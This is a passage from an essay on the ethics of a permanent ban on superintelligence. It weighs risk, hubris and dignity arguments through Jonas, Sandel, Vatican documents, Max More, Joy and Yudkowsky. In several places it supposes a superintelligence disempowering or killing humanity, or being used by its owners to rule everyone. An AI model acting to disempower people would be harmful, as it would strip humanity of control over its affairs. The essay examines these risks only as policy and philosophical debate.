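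A controllable superintelligence might also be dangerous because its owners could use it to rule everyone else, and a proof that it always obeys them would make this worse. This is still an objection about risk, but engineers cannot remove the danger; only a change in who owns and governs the system could. Someone who doubts that any institution could be trusted with so much power therefore has a good reason to support a permanent ban, probably the best one that does not appeal to hubris.

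Otherwise a permanent ban has to rest on dignity or overstepping. The bill comes closest to a dignity argument where it covers systems able to disempower humanity, since people could lose power over their affairs without anyone getting hurt. But that argument wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that left people in charge, so it would justify permanent limits on what such systems may decide, and not necessarily a permanent ban on building them.

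Someone who supports the ban only because of the risk should want the bill to include a regular review. Otherwise the ban could easily remain after the risk is gone, since Congress would have to pass a new law to end it, and people used to living without superintelligence might not press for one.

### Two philosophers of restraint

The hubris objection needs a better defence than Joy's remarks about his grandmother, and the philosopher Hans Jonas came close to providing one. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, he argued that earlier ethics dealt with actions whose effects were near at hand, whereas modern technology can affect the whole Earth and generations not yet born. He called for a new kind of humility, based on people having too much power rather than, as before, too little, because their power to act had outgrown their power to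 foresee and judge the results.

That is a careful version of the charge of overconfidence, and Jonas drew from it the rule that when the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to a prediction of disaster than to a prediction of bliss. He accepted that every action puts other people's interests at some risk, but denied that anyone may stake everything other people have. He also thought people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so a desperate gamble might be justified to avert ruin, but never to make life better.

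This is almost the opposite of Bostrom's timing model, in which a large enough gain in life expectancy can justify a large risk of extinction. Bostrom or More could reply that 170,000 deaths a day are a disaster that people need saving from, so this is the kind of gamble Jonas allowed. Jonas would have disagreed, because he regarded mortality as part of the human condition and doubted that abolishing it would be a blessing.

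His rule is hard to apply when every option risks disaster. In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that relinquishment would hand AI to rogue factions, also a prediction of disaster. Someone who gives the greatest weight to the worst prediction then has to compare two catastrophes, which means estimating probabilities again.

Jonas also wrote that people must not stake either the existence or the "essence" of humanity, and the part about essence still holds under the safety test. He thought human beings were distinctive because they can take responsibility, and that a future in which nobody could do so would be a failure even if everyone in it was content. This supports the complaint about the perfect caretaker. He tried to argue for it without religious premises, but his argument depends on a substantial claim about what human beings are for, and the book contains little to persuade someone who thinks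 contentment is what matters.

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel used something very like the safety test, asking what would be wrong with cloning or genetically enhancing children if the procedures were no riskier than ordinary pregnancy. He answered that parents who design their children lose the sense that a child is a gift. In his view, they show a drive to master what they should accept with some openness, since no one can choose everything about a child. He thought the same loss would weaken solidarity, because successful people who believe they made themselves have less reason to share with people who were unlucky.

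Sandel's argument rests on hubris rather than risk, because it condemns the designer's attitude however likely harm is. It fits genetic enhancement much better than superintelligence. Treating a child as a project may wrong the child, who exists for its own sake, but a computer program was always somebody's project. The nearest equivalent is the wish to use superintelligence to remake human nature and abolish death, which does look like a drive for mastery. But people with the same wish also take ordinary medicines, which Sandel allowed because medicine restores health and does not try to exceed it. He and More would disagree about whether curing ageing restores health or exceeds it.

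People who object that a technology oversteps a boundary also have to say where the boundary lies. Max More complained that the Pope had opposed cloning on grounds that would apply equally to identical twins. This is a good challenge because the objector has to explain why an accepted case is different. In 1978 many people thought the doctors who produced the first IVF baby were playing God, and outside the Catholic Church fairly few people say so now. Perhaps their objection was really about risk and faded as the babies turned out healthy. Or perhaps people got used to IVF, as Hillis expected them to get used to merging with robots, and people can get used to bad things too.

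### Religious statements

Recent Catholic texts stop short of saying that building superintelligence oversteps humanity's place. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, describes science and technology as part of the "collaboration of man and woman with God" in perfecting creation. It judges a technology mainly by whether people use it in ways that respect human dignity. It says the danger that AI might threaten humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but treats the misuse of AI by malicious people as more pressing.

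The Vatican uses the language of hubris in its passage on idolatry, where it warns that people who turn to AI for meaning risk making a substitute for God. It adds that humanity would be worshipping itself and would become "enslaved to its own work". This warning would apply however safe the machine was. But the sin is worshipping the machine, not building it, so a Catholic could accept the warning, use a superintelligence as a tool, and see no need for a ban.

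The note's clearest call for a prohibition concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Francis wanted to prohibit their use because he believed no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Making the weapons more accurate would not resolve this objection, which is based on human dignity. It therefore supports a permanent ban, and it is narrow enough to write into a treaty.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) opens *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building a city. Both involve building, so he was not asking people to stop. One chapter has sections on transhumanism and human limits, but it also calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance. He signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope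 Leo XIV*, 2026). The date suggests that he sees AI as a question of justice and power, much as Leo XIII saw factory work.

Two American evangelical leaders who signed the 2025 statement, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore, base their case at least partly on risk. In Hardin's announcement, Kim warned against rushing to build machines "we cannot control". Moore called superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", which may mean that it is immoral because it is dangerous or that it is immoral for other reasons too. Christian and interfaith groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside secular organisations, so others can support it without sharing their theology.

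Religious premises can also support the other side. Toth-Fejel argued against Joy partly from the belief that God made human beings in his image. He thought Joy had accepted Kaczynski's assumption that people are worth only what they can do, and so could not answer the fear that better machines would make people worthless. The Vatican likewise says that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. If this is right, being outperformed by machines does not take away anyone's dignity, and the dignity objection has to be about people losing control over their lives.

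### Eden, Babel and Icarus

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More wrote that Joy had joined a procession of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" in attacking the unlimited pursuit of knowledge. Joy had mentioned Pandora's box, and More added the Garden of Eden, the Tower of Babel and Icarus, calling them myths hostile to humanity. He said Joy should have been honest about how people had enforced limits on knowledge, including by burning books.

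Joy's essay has much more in common with the myth of Icarus than with Eden. Eden and Babel are both stories of overstepping, in which people seek knowledge that God forbade or build a tower they had no right to build. Icarus had wings that worked, but he ignored his father Daedalus's warning not to fly near the Sun. Daedalus followed his own instructions and landed safely. The story is about ignoring an operating limit, and its lesson doesn't depend on belief in gods.

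More's charge fits people who treat forbidding knowledge as an end in itself, but Joy asked for limits only on knowledge that might lead to everyone's death. The history of book-burning is a fair warning about what enforcers may do with the power to limit knowledge, but it does not show that Joy was wrong about the risk of plagues.

More also objected to Joy's use of Nietzsche. Joy had quoted Nietzsche's claim that faith in science cannot come from a calculation of usefulness, because the will to truth has constantly proved dangerous. Joy took this as a warning. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, More argued that Nietzsche meant the opposite, since he liked the danger and despised people who valued comfort. More quoted Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome while cautious people ask how man may be preserved.

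More is probably the better reader of Nietzsche, but Nietzsche's approval is not evidence that a technology is a good idea. More's own claim is more important. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and said that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival. Evidence about safety will not do much to change that view, or the opposing view that building a superintelligence is hubris and therefore wrong at any level of risk.

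More's values do not clearly support his position, though. He wanted knowledge and progress, and extinction would end both. If relinquishment reduced the risk of extinction and people could lift it later, someone who cared about the total knowledge humanity will ever gain should usually accept the delay. To reject the delay, More would have to say that the striving of people alive now matters more than what their descendants might achieve. Some people believe that, but it is an odd reason to put everybody's descendants at risk.

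### Whether motives matter

In 2001 Yudkowsky tried to explain why people kept proposing relinquishment, which he thought impossible. He wrote that people who hear of a threat would rather run from it, even if running kills them, than make a small change of course. They want to relieve the tension by doing something, even the wrong thing, and they cannot accept that some risks are necessary. He concluded that relinquishment satisfies both "the will to meddle and the need to flinch away". Toth-Fejel offered "a little psychoanalysis" of Joy himself, guessing that Joy got much of his self-worth from his achievements and therefore dreaded a world that did not need them.

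These accounts may be true, but what led someone to make an argument doesn't determine whether it is sound. A frightened person can still correctly show that a bridge will collapse.

Motives do matter when people have to take someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is very dangerous, and a calm expert says that it is. If she would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to 33 per cent. If a fearful expert would also say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true, but 80 per cent of the time when it was false, his warning should raise your estimate only to about 11 per cent. His fear makes his opinion nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 10 per cent.

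Yudkowsky's diagnosis counts a little against informal estimates of risk, such as Leslie's 30 per cent, and not at all against the argument about self-replication. It counts less against Joy than against most people, because he had spent his career making computers more powerful and had little to gain from saying that this might be a mistake. He wrote that he would be "morally obligated to stop" if he came to believe that his work made the world more dangerous. People who go ahead with a technology have motives too. Dyson described scientists drawn to nuclear weapons by their glitter, and companies that expect to make a fortune from superintelligence have an obvious reason to think they can control it.

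Part of Yudkowsky's diagnosis was a prediction that can be checked. He thought people who advocated relinquishment would be very unlikely to accept, or plan for, the possibility that AI might arrive despite them. The 2025 statement contains no such plan. But the MIRI draft treaty is largely about what to do when somebody cheats, and Lifland would return to slow development if negotiations with China failed. The diagnosis would now apply to Yudkowsky himself, since he supports a ban. But he expects the ban to fail, so his support is hard to explain as flinching from unpleasant possibilities.

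### Planning for the whole species

Joy accused the leading advocates of these technologies of lacking humility, and More accused Joy of the same. He suggested that having a staff of engineers to do his bidding had kept Joy from seeing that six billion people would not go along with his "master plan". Yudkowsky made a similar point about regulators in 2001, writing that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" does not tend to work as a social process.

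This is a good charge of overconfidence. If engineers overestimate their ability to design machines, lawmakers presumably overestimate theirs to design bans. A treaty that has to control chips, research and rival armies is also a complicated system, and nobody has tested it. Anyone who uses Joy's remark about design abilities to raise their estimate of the risk of going ahead should also raise their estimate of the risk that a ban will fail or that its enforcers will abuse their power.

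However, a mistaken ban is less bad than mistakenly allowing superintelligence, because lawmakers can usually amend a ban, but nobody would be left to fix the mistake if a superintelligence killed everyone. This argument is weaker if the ban creates an authority that nobody can remove, so it supports the more modest proposals much more than a world government with a monopoly on computing.

The complaint that a ban oversteps, because nobody has the right to decide for the whole species, applies at least as much to the builders. In the same paper, Yudkowsky described his own project as an attempt to create "a messenger to send on ahead to find humanity's destiny". He recommended speeding up the technologies one likes, partly because this starts to work without first winning much political power. That practical advantage also lets a small group go ahead without persuading anybody else. Supporters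 of a ban have to win votes and get treaties signed, and they can lose, whereas a company that builds a superintelligence decides for everyone without asking, and voters cannot undo that decision if it turns out badly.
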